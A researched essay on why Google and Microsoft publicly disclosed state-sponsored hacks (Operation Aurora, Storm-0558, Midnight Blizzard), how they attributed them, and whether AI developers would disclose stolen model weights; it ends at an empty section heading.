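# Why large technology companies publicly disclose state intrusions, and whether AI developers would

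## What does it mean to disclose a state intrusion voluntarily?

A state intrusion is unauthorised access to a company's systems by hackers who work for a government, or who investigators believe do. The hackers are usually spying, so they copy emails, source code or passwords and try to leave unnoticed. The company often has reasons to keep quiet too, because customers may leave, regulators may ask questions, and the company may do business in the country behind the attack. Even so, some of the largest technology companies have publicly disclosed intrusions by a foreign state's hackers, and several have named the country they blamed.

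A company discloses a state intrusion voluntarily if no law clearly requires the announcement when the company makes it. This definition can be hard to apply because a company tells different people at different times, can identify the culprit vaguely or precisely, and may be legally free to stay silent when someone else is about to reveal the intrusion. Predicting whether an AI developer would disclose a similar theft requires first separating these factors, and three well-documented cases help to do this.

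### The main cases

In December 2009 Google detected an attack on its corporate systems, now known as Operation Aurora. The intruders stole intellectual property and targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google made the attack public on 12 January 2010 in a blog post, *A new approach to China* (2010), where it also said it was no longer willing to censor its Chinese search results.

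From May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. The group used a stolen signing key, a secret cryptographic key that a service uses to mark logins as genuine, to forge tokens, the signed data that proves a user has logged in. A customer alerted Microsoft in June, and Microsoft (2023) published its first account on 11 July.

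In late November 2023, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into an old test account at the company by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The group then copied emails belonging to Microsoft's senior leaders and its cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later (Microsoft, 2024).

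| Company | Intruder | Date detected | Date made public | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unnamed attackers, "originating from China" (Operation Aurora) | Mid-December 2009 | 12 January 2010 | Google |
| Microsoft | Storm-0558, linked to China | 15–16 June 2023 | 11 July 2023 | US State Department |
| Microsoft | Midnight Blizzard, linked to Russia | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | Microsoft |

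About four weeks passed between detection and announcement for Google, 25 days for Storm-0558 and seven days for Midnight Blizzard. In all three cases the company was already talking to somebody outside the company before the announcement, so these gaps were not periods of secrecy.

### Customers, agencies and the public

A company that discovers an intrusion can tell the customers or other organisations whose data the hackers reached, government agencies, or the public. Telling those affected is called victim notification, and a company can do it without telling anyone else.

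The Storm-0558 case shows how far apart in time the three can be. The fullest chronology is in the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The State Department contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft told a British organisation on 19 June that it was a victim, and told the US Commerce Department on 23 June. It began writing to affected individuals around 4 July and gave the FBI a list of affected accounts on 10 July. It posted publicly the next day, by which time some victims had known for three weeks.

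Disclosures did not always reach their intended audience, and informing one audience did not ensure that others knew. Some victims took Microsoft's notifications for spam. Don Bacon, a US congressman, received an email prompting him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. He found out what had happened when the FBI contacted him a month later. Commerce learned only from the public post that Microsoft was going to name it as a victim.

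Dealing with agencies had complications of its own. Microsoft could not simply hand over victims' names, since law and contracts limited what it could share without their consent, and it suggested that the government get a warrant. So the law sometimes holds a company back from disclosing as well as pushing it to disclose. But some of the delay was Microsoft's choice. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company put off approaching CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, until it was surer of the facts. (It also spoke to the Chinese government, on 17 August, after it had closed the hole.)

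The first victims in the Midnight Blizzard case were Microsoft's own employees, whose mailboxes the hackers had read. In an update of 8 March, Microsoft (2024) explained that some of the stolen emails contained secrets that customers had shared with it, and that it was contacting those customers as it found them. Google wrote in 2010 that the hackers who attacked it had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and that it was notifying those companies and working with the US authorities.

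All this makes "the company kept silent" ambiguous. A firm that published nothing may have briefed the FBI and every affected customer within days, and a firm that published a frank blog post may have left some victims unsure whether its email to them was a scam.

### From a country to a government

Attribution means saying who was behind an intrusion. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin's paper for the Hoover Institution, separates three findings that the word covers: which machine the attack came from, which person was at the keyboard, and which party is ultimately responsible. Lin gives the example of an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. The man controlling her machine is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen but belongs to a Russian crime gang, whose boss recently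 had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence who mentioned having trouble with the site that was attacked. The answer could be Arkansas, Greece, China or Russia, depending on what "responsible" means.

Companies' public statements follow a slightly different scale of strength, and the weakest name only the place an attack came from. Google wrote that the attack was "originating from China" but did not accuse the Chinese state of carrying it out. Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, wrote the following day that the attribution to the Chinese government was unclear. Google's discussion of censorship and surveillance in the same post suggested that the state was responsible, but a suggestion is easier to deny than an accusation, and a careful reader should record only the claim Google made.

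A company makes a stronger claim when it names a group. Investigators link the intrusion to others with similar tools, targets and habits, and attribute them all to one team. Microsoft's names also reflect how sure it is. "Typhoon" means a state group from China and "Blizzard" one from Russia, while "Storm" is a temporary label for a group whose origin or identity Microsoft hasn't yet established with high confidence. The name Storm-0558 was therefore a sign of caution. In its technical analysis of the July 2023 intrusion, Microsoft had high confidence that Storm-0558 was a distinct group, but only "moderate confidence" that it was based in China. The evidence included the hackers' core hours, which matched a Monday-to-Friday working week in China. That suggests salaried work but doesn't identify the employer.

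The strongest claim names a government, or a particular service within one. Microsoft came close when its first post called Midnight Blizzard a "Russian state-sponsored actor". It attributes the more specific claim, that the group is the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, to the US and UK governments. It makes sense to leave that claim to governments, which can draw on spies and intercepted communications. Lin also argues that a finding of ultimate responsibility depends largely on legal and political judgement, in addition to facts. A company can reasonably decide that this judgement isn't its to make.

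The strength of a statement is separate from its reliability, because a vague statement may rest on excellent evidence and a precise one on evidence that outsiders can't check. In a notice about researcher Florian Egloff's work, the University of Oxford said that public attributions by states and security companies often lack both transparency and verifiability.

### Degrees of "voluntary"

Disclosure is about as voluntary as it can be when a company has no duty to tell anyone and is the only one that knows about the intrusion. Most real cases are less voluntary.

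Sometimes the company has to tell certain people and is free as to the rest. When Microsoft announced the Midnight Blizzard attack, it was also, according to the securities filing that Microsoft (2024) made the same day, notifying regulators about unauthorised access to personal information. Telling a regulator about personal data is a much narrower act than telling the world about Russian hackers. (Listed companies in the US also have to report cyber incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important, under a rule known as Item 1.05, which complicates this case further.)

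In other cases no law requires the company to disclose the intrusion, but circumstances force it to. A victim may go public, an agency may issue a warning, or a reporter may call for comment. The announcement is then legally voluntary, but the company has chosen only its timing and wording.

Four tests help to place a given case on this scale.

1. Was there a duty to make this statement? The duty has to match the audience, the date and the content. A company bound to report that an incident took place is not thereby bound to name a country. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that US cloud providers report every suspected state intrusion to the government "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation to report", and it would hardly have needed to if a general obligation had existed. It also suggested writing the requirement into federal contracts, which is a reminder that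 duties don't all come from statutes.

2. Who detected the intrusion? A company that finds the hackers itself controls the news, at least at first. With Storm-0558 the State Department found them, thanks to an alert that its staff had built and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one. From the first day, then, a government department knew something that Microsoft did not.

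3. Would it have come out anyway? This one calls for a guess about a world that didn't happen, so it deserves the least confidence. The useful evidence is how many outsiders knew and what they were inclined to do. By 11 July 2023 the State and Commerce Departments, the FBI, CISA, British officials and a couple of dozen victim organisations knew something about Storm-0558, which makes lasting silence hard to imagine. A day after Microsoft's post, CISA and the FBI, in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), described how a federal agency had spotted the intruders in its logs. That advisory cited Microsoft's post, however, so it can't prove that the agencies would have published without it. Operation Aurora is a warning against assuming that secrets shared by many people always get out. The attackers had targeted more than two dozen companies, but Google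 was the only one that both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China, according to a Council on Foreign Relations summary that the board cites.

4. Did the company say more than it had to? What matters is the surplus: a named country, technical details that help others defend themselves, an admission that no rule demanded. Google's surplus was large, since it discussed human rights and its future in China in what could have been a short security notice. A surplus can serve the company too. Microsoft's announcement about Midnight Blizzard included the assurance that no vulnerability in its products or services had caused the attack, which was useful to customers and at least as useful to Microsoft.

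The tests can produce different results for the same case. Microsoft learned of Storm-0558 from a customer and probably couldn't have kept it quiet, so the announcement looks forced, but the company might still have published far less. The tests also don't settle motive, since a company may disclose for commercial reasons when it has no obligation to, or may have wanted to disclose even though the law required it.

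### Model weights

For an AI developer, the most sensitive thing a state could steal is probably a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns during training and that encode what it can do. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, but they are still files, and whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND, which has studied how to protect weights, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work because they hold the result of all the data, computing power and engineering that went into training (RAND, 2024). It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost a thief less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work that out from the weights.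 A state that stole the weights could use the model without paying for its training, and without restrictions or monitoring. If the model were good at finding flaws in software, for example, it would be valuable to an intelligence service. A later RAND report covers another target, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are much harder to protect because they are spread over code, documents and people's heads.

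A theft of weights would also look different under the second and third tests. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because the hackers were reading the State Department's own mail. Stolen weights belong to the developer, so there may be no customer in a position to notice the theft. The developer might not notice either. SecurityWeek points out that an advanced intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unaltered. RAND is somewhat more hopeful about detection, since moving terabytes of data out of a network is easier to spot than moving a few emails. But if anyone does detect the theft, it will most likely be the company itself, and nobody else would have to know for a while.

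## What did Google disclose about Operation Aurora in 2010, and why?

In December 2009 Google was in much the same position an AI developer might be in after a theft of its model weights. It had found the intruders itself and could probably have kept quiet, as most of the other victims did. But it announced the hack and its decision on censorship in the same blog post, so its reasons for disclosing the hack are hard to separate from its reasons for confronting Beijing.

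### The intrusion

The security firm McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora. Current and former US officials told Nakashima (2013), in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, that the hackers got in by spear phishing. They fooled a Google employee into clicking a link that downloaded a malicious program. The officials said that by December 2009 the hackers had been inside Google's servers for at least a year. Researchers at the security company Damballa traced the first tests of the attack's botnet, a network of hijacked computers that the hackers controlled, only to July 2009, according to Prince (2010), in *Google Attack Performed by 'Amateur' Botnet*. Both accounts could be right if the hackers changed tools. Google did not say in its post when the hackers got in.

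Once inside, the hackers impersonated the employee and used his credentials to look around. They then copied source code to servers at Rackspace, a hosting company in Texas, perhaps because traffic to an ordinary host would be harder to trace back to them. This account is from Microsoft's *More details on the Google cyberattack*, a blog commentary rather than a forensic report, so it deserves some caution.

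### What Google claimed in January 2010

David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, signed the post. His account of when Google detected the attack and of the theft of intellectual property has held up. He also called the attack "highly sophisticated", which is more doubtful because Damballa's researchers described the botnet as amateur.

Drummond did not say what kind of intellectual property the hackers took, as BetaNews' *The Google attack* (2010) pointed out that week. In April the New York Times, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that the stolen property included the source code of Gaia, the password system that controls access to almost all of Google's web services. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* repeated this and added that the passwords themselves were apparently safe. In 2013 Nakashima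 wrote, incorrectly, that Drummond had reported the theft of the search engine's source code in his post.

Drummond's figure of at least twenty other targets, in industries from finance to chemicals, was conservative. Within two days, Helft and Markoff (2010), in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, cited independent researchers who counted at least 34. A later estimate, in eWeek's *HBGary E-mail Says DuPont Hit by China's Operation Aurora Attack*, was about 200, though it isn't clear what counted as a victim.

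Drummond also wrote that Google had evidence to suggest that "a primary goal" of the attackers was to reach the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but he didn't describe the evidence. By Google's account, the hackers largely failed. They appeared to have got into two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any email. Drummond's phrase "a primary goal" allows for other targets, so the later reports of a very different target don't contradict it.

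Readers most often misunderstood Google's claim about dozens of other Gmail accounts. These belonged to advocates of human rights in China, based in the United States, China and Europe, and third parties appeared to have accessed them routinely. Google discovered this during its investigation, but Drummond called it "independent of the attack on Google" and thought the access most likely came through phishing or malware on the owners' computers. Google was therefore describing two separate events. The break-in at the company barely touched activists' mail, while the long-running surveillance of activists did not involve breaking into Google.

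Journalists soon treated the attack on Google and the break-ins to activists' accounts as one event. The Washington Times (2010) reported in March that "the attackers" had broken into the accounts by phishing or malware, and *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) described the break-ins as a second branch of the same attack. Drummond had encouraged the mistake by separating the two events and then, a few paragraphs later, citing "these attacks and the surveillance they have uncovered" as a joint reason for reviewing Google's business in China.

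One of the activists was Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old Stanford student and the daughter of Tibetan refugees. In early January, university officials told her to contact Google. Drummond told her that someone in China had hacked her account, and Google borrowed her laptop to examine it. Helft and Markoff report that the company found no malware on it, although someone had certainly entered the account. Phishing or a stolen password would explain this.

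Nearly half of the post was about China rather than hacking. Google had opened its censored search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006, believing that more access to information would outweigh the harm of removing some results. Drummond wrote that the attacks, the surveillance and a year of tightening limits on free speech had changed the company's mind. Google would talk to the Chinese government about running an unfiltered search engine legally, and it accepted that it might have to close Google.cn and perhaps its Chinese offices. Drummond stressed that executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of staff in China, presumably because Google feared that the authorities might punish those employees.

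### How the blame moved to Beijing

The post named China but did not attribute the attack to any government, as CECC, the US congressional commission that monitors human rights in China, noted in its summary. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, hinted at more in an interview with Zakaria (2010), *A Conversation With Google's Chairman and CEO*. He said Google had found plenty of evidence that someone was monitoring Chinese dissidents but lacked clear evidence of who, and added, "you can draw your own conclusions."

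The first technical evidence of a link to China was weak. Joe Stewart, a researcher at the security firm SecureWorks, found that the malware checked its data for corruption with an unusual algorithm whose source code seemed to exist only on Chinese websites. He inferred that the malware's author reads Chinese, according to the blogger Dissent (2010) in *Security researcher IDs China link in Google hack*. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show who employed the author.

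US officials avoided accusing China themselves and left that to Google, which in turn left the public to draw the conclusion. Google had briefed the State Department, and Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, responded to the post by saying that "we look to the Chinese government for an explanation" (Mark, 2010, *Google May Pull Plug on China*). In a speech on 21 January, she asked Beijing for a thorough and transparent investigation. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, said in its report of the speech that there was no hard evidence of a government role. Gary Locke, the Commerce Secretary, referred to the intrusion "that Google attributes to China", a phrase that eWeek's *Google, U.S. Rhetoric Leaves China Unmoved* quotes and that a White House spokesman also used.

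The accusation became much more specific in November 2010, when WikiLeaks began releasing American diplomatic cables. Early that year a diplomat in Beijing had written to Washington that, according to a "well-placed contact", the Chinese government had coordinated the intrusion at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. In the same cable, reposted as *US embassy cables* (2010), another contact claimed that a top leader was working with Baidu, Google's main Chinese competitor, against Google. The Politburo claim was one diplomat's record of what one unnamed person had said, though the press widely reported it as confirmation. The Associated Press, in Daily Herald's *U.S. cable*, cautioned that nobody could verify the details, and the New York Times, in a report carried by NDTV, warned that the cables appeared to contain suppositions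 that diplomats had simply passed along.

Security researchers were even more careful. In 2012 Symantec described a group it named after "Elderwood", a word that recurred in the attackers' code, and linked it to the Google breach. The group's second most common targets, after the defence industry's suppliers, were organisations concerned with human rights in Tibet, according to Business Insurance's *Hundreds more cyber attacks linked to 2009 Google breach*. Symantec said only that such an operation needed the resources of a large criminal organisation, a state or a state-backed group, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealing US business secrets* reported. A year later it wrote about Hidden Lynx, a Chinese hacking group that may have taken part in Aurora, and again did not allege government involvement, according to Insurance Journal's *Hacker Group in China Linked to Cyberattacks Against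 U.S. Firms* (2013).

By 2022 Google spoke more openly about who was behind Aurora. In a speech that July, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, called it "an attack attributed to the Chinese government", though he did not say who had attributed it (Walker, 2022). The Cyber Safety Review Board has since linked Storm-0558, the group behind the Microsoft key theft, to the Aurora hackers.

The Chinese government was probably responsible. Criminals would find it hard to sell the subject lines of a dissident's email, and the interest in Tibetan groups fits a Chinese intelligence service better than anyone else. But the published case rests on the choice of targets and on anonymous sources. Google's original wording matched what outsiders could check in 2010, and arguably matches what they can check now.

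### What the post left out

The most serious omission became widely known in May 2013, when Nakashima reported in the Washington Post that the hackers had also reached a Google database with years of information about surveillance orders. It covered thousands of orders from judges around the United States that let law enforcement agencies monitor suspects' email. The most sensitive came from the court that approves surveillance of foreign spies, diplomats and suspected terrorists. The officials she interviewed thought the hackers wanted to learn which Chinese agents the Americans had identified. An agent who knows he is under surveillance can destroy evidence and leave the country, or feed false information to the people watching him.

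Google did not tell the public, but it alerted the FBI soon after discovering the breach, and the FBI's director briefed President Obama. The FBI then sent an agent to Google's headquarters in California to conduct a national security investigation, but the company turned him away because it had no guarantees about the scope of his inquiry. Google argued for months with the FBI and the Justice Department over access to technical logs. The FBI eventually concluded that the breach had done no damage to national security.

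How far this discredits the January post depends on when Google found out, which the reporting doesn't establish. Nakashima writes that technicians made the discovery while Google was responding to the breach. She describes it after the public announcement but gives no date, so Drummond may not have known on 12 January. If he did, he may not have been free to say so, because orders from the foreign surveillance court are classified. Part of the story reported in 2013 had already appeared in January 2010, when the journalist Robert McMillan cited an unnamed source who said that the hackers apparently reached a system that helped Google comply with search warrants. A reader quotes McMillan in the comments on *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, and criticises Schneier for first presenting the claim as fact and then calling it an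 unconfirmed rumour.

Google and the FBI declined to comment on the 2013 report, and independent support for it is weak. A month earlier, David Aucsmith, a senior Microsoft official, had told a conference that hackers had also targeted Microsoft, looking for accounts under lawful wiretap orders. Microsoft then disputed that the campaign had compromised its servers, and Aucsmith said he had not meant to cite any specific Microsoft findings.

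Even so, several officials described the database breach in consistent detail, and it is the best reason to treat the post as a selective account. Google told the public about the victims who would win it sympathy, but not about the records that would have embarrassed both it and the FBI, which it reported to the FBI. When Zakaria asked why Google had gone public before trying to settle the matter with the Chinese government, Schmidt replied, "We don't want to keep secrets." At that point Google was keeping secret the names of the other companies and what the hackers had stolen, and it may already have been keeping the database breach secret too.

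### What the other victims said

Adobe published a statement within hours of Google's post. It said it had become aware on 2 January of a "sophisticated, coordinated attack" on its own and other companies' corporate networks, and had no evidence that the hackers had compromised sensitive information (Threatpost, 2010). It did not say where the attack came from (The Irish Times, 2010). Adobe first said it did not know whether the attack was connected to the one on Google, but soon conceded that the two appeared to be related (iTnews, *Adobe hit by Chinese Google attack*, 2010). Google was notifying other victims at the time and Adobe was in touch with other companies, so Adobe may well have known that Google's post was coming. If so, Adobe chose when to disclose after Google had made silence riskier.

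Other companies said even less. Dark Reading's *More Victims Of Chinese Hacking Attacks Come Forward* (2010) collected their statements three days after Google's post.

| Company | Statement in January 2010 | Confirmed an intrusion | Named China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Detected an attack in mid-December and lost intellectual property | Yes | Yes, as the place of origin |
| Adobe | Learned on 2 January of an attack on its network and others' | Yes | No |
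| Rackspace | Hackers compromised one server but no customer data | Yes | Not in the statement quoted |
| Symantec | Is a regular target and was investigating | No | No |
| Northrop Grumman | Does not comment on specific attacks | No | No |

The Council on Foreign Relations' claim that only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China therefore holds, if "blamed China" means naming the country. Two smaller organisations came close. VerticalNews China, a US news site, said that an attack that week had come from China, but the attackers had flooded its site with traffic rather than breaking in. A Los Angeles law firm that was suing the Chinese government over software piracy reported phishing emails similar to those used against Google, but its lawyer said he couldn't know whether the same people had sent them.

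The hackers had exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Microsoft published a security bulletin on the flaw on 14 January, and BetaNews observed that it did not mention China.

A year later, most of the victims still hadn't identified themselves, according to eWeek. Activists from the Anonymous movement had by then broken into the security company HBGary and released its emails, and journalists found in them that DuPont and Morgan Stanley had suffered such attacks. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said in 2022 that Google's openness had "allowed" other companies to come forward, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacking Google* (2022). Perhaps it did in later years, but most of Aurora's own victims did not come forward.

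The other companies' silence is good evidence that Google's announcement was voluntary. Dozens of them declined to confirm the campaign even after Google had drawn the world's attention to it, so Google could very likely have kept quiet too. Its one special difficulty was that it had to warn Seldon, and might have had to warn other activists, any of whom could have told reporters.

### Why Google went public

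Google gave several reasons at the time and has added to them since. Its spokesman Gabriel Stricker told Helft and Markoff that the company went public partly to alert activists that someone might have compromised their accounts. This was surely sincere, but it cannot explain much by itself. Google had reached Seldon without any public statement, and declined to say whether it had contacted others in the same way. A public warning would help people Google had failed to identify, and Drummond did include advice on anti-virus software and suspicious links. But a company with only that aim would not have needed to threaten to leave China.

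In 2022 Walker emphasized a different reason. He said other companies either hadn't discovered the attacks or hadn't wanted to disclose them, so Google felt it had to tell the world about the impact, the hackers' methods and the industries at risk. He had previously prosecuted technology crimes, and remembered how hard it was to get companies to come forward. Drummond's post did list the industries, but it didn't explain how the hackers broke into Google's network, which a security team elsewhere would most have wanted to know. Google may have shared such details privately with the government and other victims, as Walker says it did. That would be a reason for private briefings, but a public post without technical details is a poor way to warn a security team. Walker was also speaking twelve years later, at a cybersecurity conference, when Google was promoting its own openness about security.

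The censorship dispute explains more of what Google did. In 2008 Chinese officials asked it to censor results on Google.com as well as Google.cn. The arrangement nearly collapsed before they dropped the demand after the Beijing Olympics. Later, according to The Wall Street Journal (2010), the authorities told Google that it needed more licences, accused it of carrying too much pornography, made it disable some features and blocked YouTube. GigaLaw's *Cables Shed Light on China's Focus on Google* (2010) recounts an American diplomat's report from May 2009 that Li Changchun, the Party's senior propaganda official, was surprised to find that he could search in Chinese on Google's main international site. A former Google executive told Helft and Markoff that the company had considered leaving China before. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that it was still weighing its options when it discovered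 the attack, which he called the "straw that broke the camel's back".

On this account, the hack triggered a decision that had been coming for a year or more. It also gave Google a better public case for leaving than censorship alone, because Google had agreed to the censorship in 2006. But the account does not fully explain why Google announced both at once, since it could have left over censorship without mentioning that hackers had stolen its property.

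Google disclosed the attack partly because of who controlled the company. Brin left the Soviet Union with his family at age six, and told the Journal that he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" in China's censorship and its surveillance of dissidents. He took charge of the investigation and moved his office into the security team's building, according to a Journal article quoted in The Forward's *Slaves We Were*. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that Schmidt wanted to stay in China and press Google's principles from the inside, and that Brin and other executives prevailed. Brin prevailed partly because he and co-founder Larry Page held 58% of shareholder votes, while Schmidt held less than 10%, as reported in *Google Founders Likely Force Behind China Stand*.

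Accounts of the quarrel differ on how Schmidt took the decision. Weintraub (2011), in *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end*, relays Ken Auletta's argument in the New Yorker that Schmidt was upset when Page sided with Brin, and that this was a turning point in his decision to step down as chief executive. Truthdig's *Google Denies WikiLeaks Censorship* reports that Schmidt told the BBC he was the most pro-China of the three but was happy with the decision, which they had made jointly. The insiders' versions and Schmidt's are both self-interested, but they agree that he was the one who leaned towards staying in China.

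They disagreed, however, about whether to keep censoring, and none of these accounts describes an argument over whether to reveal the hack. Brin's convictions are therefore good evidence about why Google left China but only indirect evidence about why it disclosed the hack. If Brin saw the spying on activists as the last straw, he would naturally want to say so in public, but that is an inference.

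Sceptics had a simpler explanation, that Google was losing in China anyway. The figures of the time don't really support it.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Google | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatCounter, end of 2009 | Share of the search market | 43% | 56% |
| comScore | Share of the search market | 31% | 64% |
| Analysys, last quarter of 2009 | Share of the search market | 35.6% | 58.4% |
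| Piper Jaffray | Share of searches | 30% | 65% |
| Piper Jaffray | Share of spending on paid search | 26% | 71% |

The Analysys figures come from Tech Wire Asia's *Baidu posts jump in 4Q earnings as revenue climbs* and the others from Boulton (2010), in *Google Leads U.S. in Search as It Mulls Exit from China*. The estimates differ widely, but all of them make Google a clear second, and its share was rising. StatCounter had put that share at just 30% in July 2009. According to testimony to USCC (2010), a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Google's share of Chinese search revenue rose from 15% in mid-2006 to more than a third at the end of 2009. Google had just had its best year in China, so it probably wasn't leaving because the business was failing.

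A better version of the commercial argument is that China mattered little to Google's income. An analyst at Jefferies quoted by Boulton put Google's Chinese revenue in 2009 at $250 million to $300 million, or 1.1% to 1.3% of the total. Google could afford to offend Beijing, while a company that made a fifth of its money in China might have stayed silent about the same intrusion. Fortune (2010) added that Google's prospects there were worse than its market share implied, because Chinese firms with government favour kept copying its products. But low stakes only made the announcement affordable and don't explain why Google made it, and companies with even less at risk in China stayed silent.

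Google did gain political support at home. Human rights activists and members of Congress had criticized its censored search engine for years, and Mark found the first responses in Washington uniformly supportive. David Kaplan, debating a colleague in Fortune (2010), suspected that Google's motive was long-term profit, because the company "enhances its standing in the American imagination". This is hard to test. If Google wanted praise, it chose an expensive way to get it, but executives can believe in a principle and also enjoy being praised for it.

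A later event helps to separate the hacking from the censorship. In June 2011, more than a year after it stopped censoring search in China, Google announced that hackers in China had used phishing to get into the personal Gmail accounts of hundreds of people, among them US government officials, Chinese political activists and journalists, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Hackers infiltrated personal Gmail accounts, Google says* (2011). It had no exit to justify this time. So Google was willing to disclose Chinese hacking for its own sake, at least once it had already paid most of the price of angering Beijing. (In the 2011 case the hackers had tricked users rather than broken into Google, which is a less embarrassing thing to admit.)

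Most likely, the spying on activists turned an old dispute over censorship into a decision to confront China, Brin and Page had the votes to insist on it, and the money at stake was too small to stop them. Publishing the hack was part of the confrontation. Google probably also wanted to protect activists and warn other companies, which would explain some of what the post contained. If this reading is right, the disclosure depended on circumstances that few other companies share.

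### What it cost

The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied in January that China's internet was open and that foreign companies had to obey Chinese law. "Google is no exception," its spokesman Ma Zhaoxu said, according to CECC. Chinese officials also denied any part in the hacking. For the next two months Google kept censoring Google.cn while it negotiated, and it postponed the launch of two Android phones in China, according to eWeek.

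On 22 March Google stopped censoring its search results on Google.cn. Drummond wrote in an update that the Chinese government had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. Google therefore began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its Hong Kong site, where it offered uncensored results in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Drummond called this "entirely legal". Google kept its research staff and a sales team in China, and Drummond repeated that nobody should hold its Chinese employees responsible for its decisions.

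Beijing called the move "totally wrong". China's internet filters blocked some of the Hong Kong results for mainland users, so much of the censorship continued, now carried out by the state instead of Google. TOM Group, a Hong Kong media company, dropped its search agreement with Google, citing the need to follow Chinese law, the Journal reported. By the middle of March, Google's shares had already fallen 9.7% for the year and Baidu's had risen 38%, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010), though other news must have contributed to both changes.

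No other large American technology company followed. Schmidt said in April that he didn't expect many to, as reported in *Google doesn't expect other firms to take on China* (2010).

Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from 35.6% at the end of 2009 to 30.9% in the first quarter of 2010 and 24.2% in the second, according to Analysys. Baidu gained nearly all of the share Google lost in the second quarter. *Google defends shrinking China market share* (McDonald, 2010) reported these figures and said Google was still hiring for at least 40 posts in China. The government had renewed the licence for Google.cn in July. By then the site was mainly a page with a button linking to Google's Hong Kong site, which still worked for most users most of the time. Press reports conflict on Analysys's figure for the end of 2010. Netimperative gave 23.1%, while others gave 19.6%.

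Google's revenue in China held up better than its market share. Estimates of its Chinese revenue for 2010 ranged from $250 million to $600 million, no lower than those for 2009, because Chinese exporters kept buying advertisements to reach customers abroad. The larger loss was future growth. Benton Institute's *Baidu will take a long, hard look at Google* reported that China's search market grew by 39% in 2009 to about $1 billion, and analysts expected it to keep growing quickly. Enders Analysis' *Google.cn shutdown could cost $2-4bn to 2015* (2010) estimated that over six years Google would lose revenue equal to 8.5% to 17% of its total 2009 revenue.

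## What did Microsoft disclose about the Storm-0558 key theft, and how accurate was it?

Google discovered its intrusion itself and could choose whether to disclose it. Microsoft didn't have that choice in 2023, because a customer noticed the Storm-0558 intrusion first. But only Microsoft could investigate how the hackers had obtained its signing key. It published an explanation it couldn't support and didn't correct it for six months.

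### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token and signs it with a private key that only Microsoft should hold. The email service checks the signature against a published list of public keys, each matching one private key, and lets the user in if the signature fits a key on the list. So anyone who steals a private key can sign a token containing a victim's email address and pass the check without a password. The thief can forge the token offline, which leaves no trace among the tokens Microsoft has issued, according to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz.

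Microsoft ran separate systems for consumer accounts, such as Outlook.com, and for the enterprise accounts of businesses and governments. A consumer key was not supposed to give access to enterprise mail.

Storm-0558 stole a consumer key that Microsoft had created in April 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had automated the replacement of its enterprise keys but still replaced consumer keys rarely and by hand. After the manual process led to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no system to alert staff when an old key was still active. Microsoft no longer signed tokens with the 2016 key, but in 2023 its systems still accepted tokens signed with it.

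An old consumer key would have exposed only consumer mail without a separate flaw. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) dates that flaw to September 2018, when the company began publishing a combined list of consumer and enterprise keys for applications that served both kinds of account. These applications had to check both that a signature was valid and that the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft explained this in its documentation, but the libraries it gave developers checked only the signature. In 2022 Microsoft's email developers switched to the combined list and wrongly assumed that the libraries did both checks, which allowed a token signed with a consumer key to open a government mailbox.

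A further design flaw helped the hackers stay in. Once a forged token had got them into the web version of Outlook, they could request a fresh token for the mail server and later present that one to obtain another. Microsoft (2023) described this in its technical analysis, along with the scripts that the hackers used to download messages and attachments. The Board concluded that the stolen key and the missing check together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. (Exchange Online is Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations.)

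### What the hackers took

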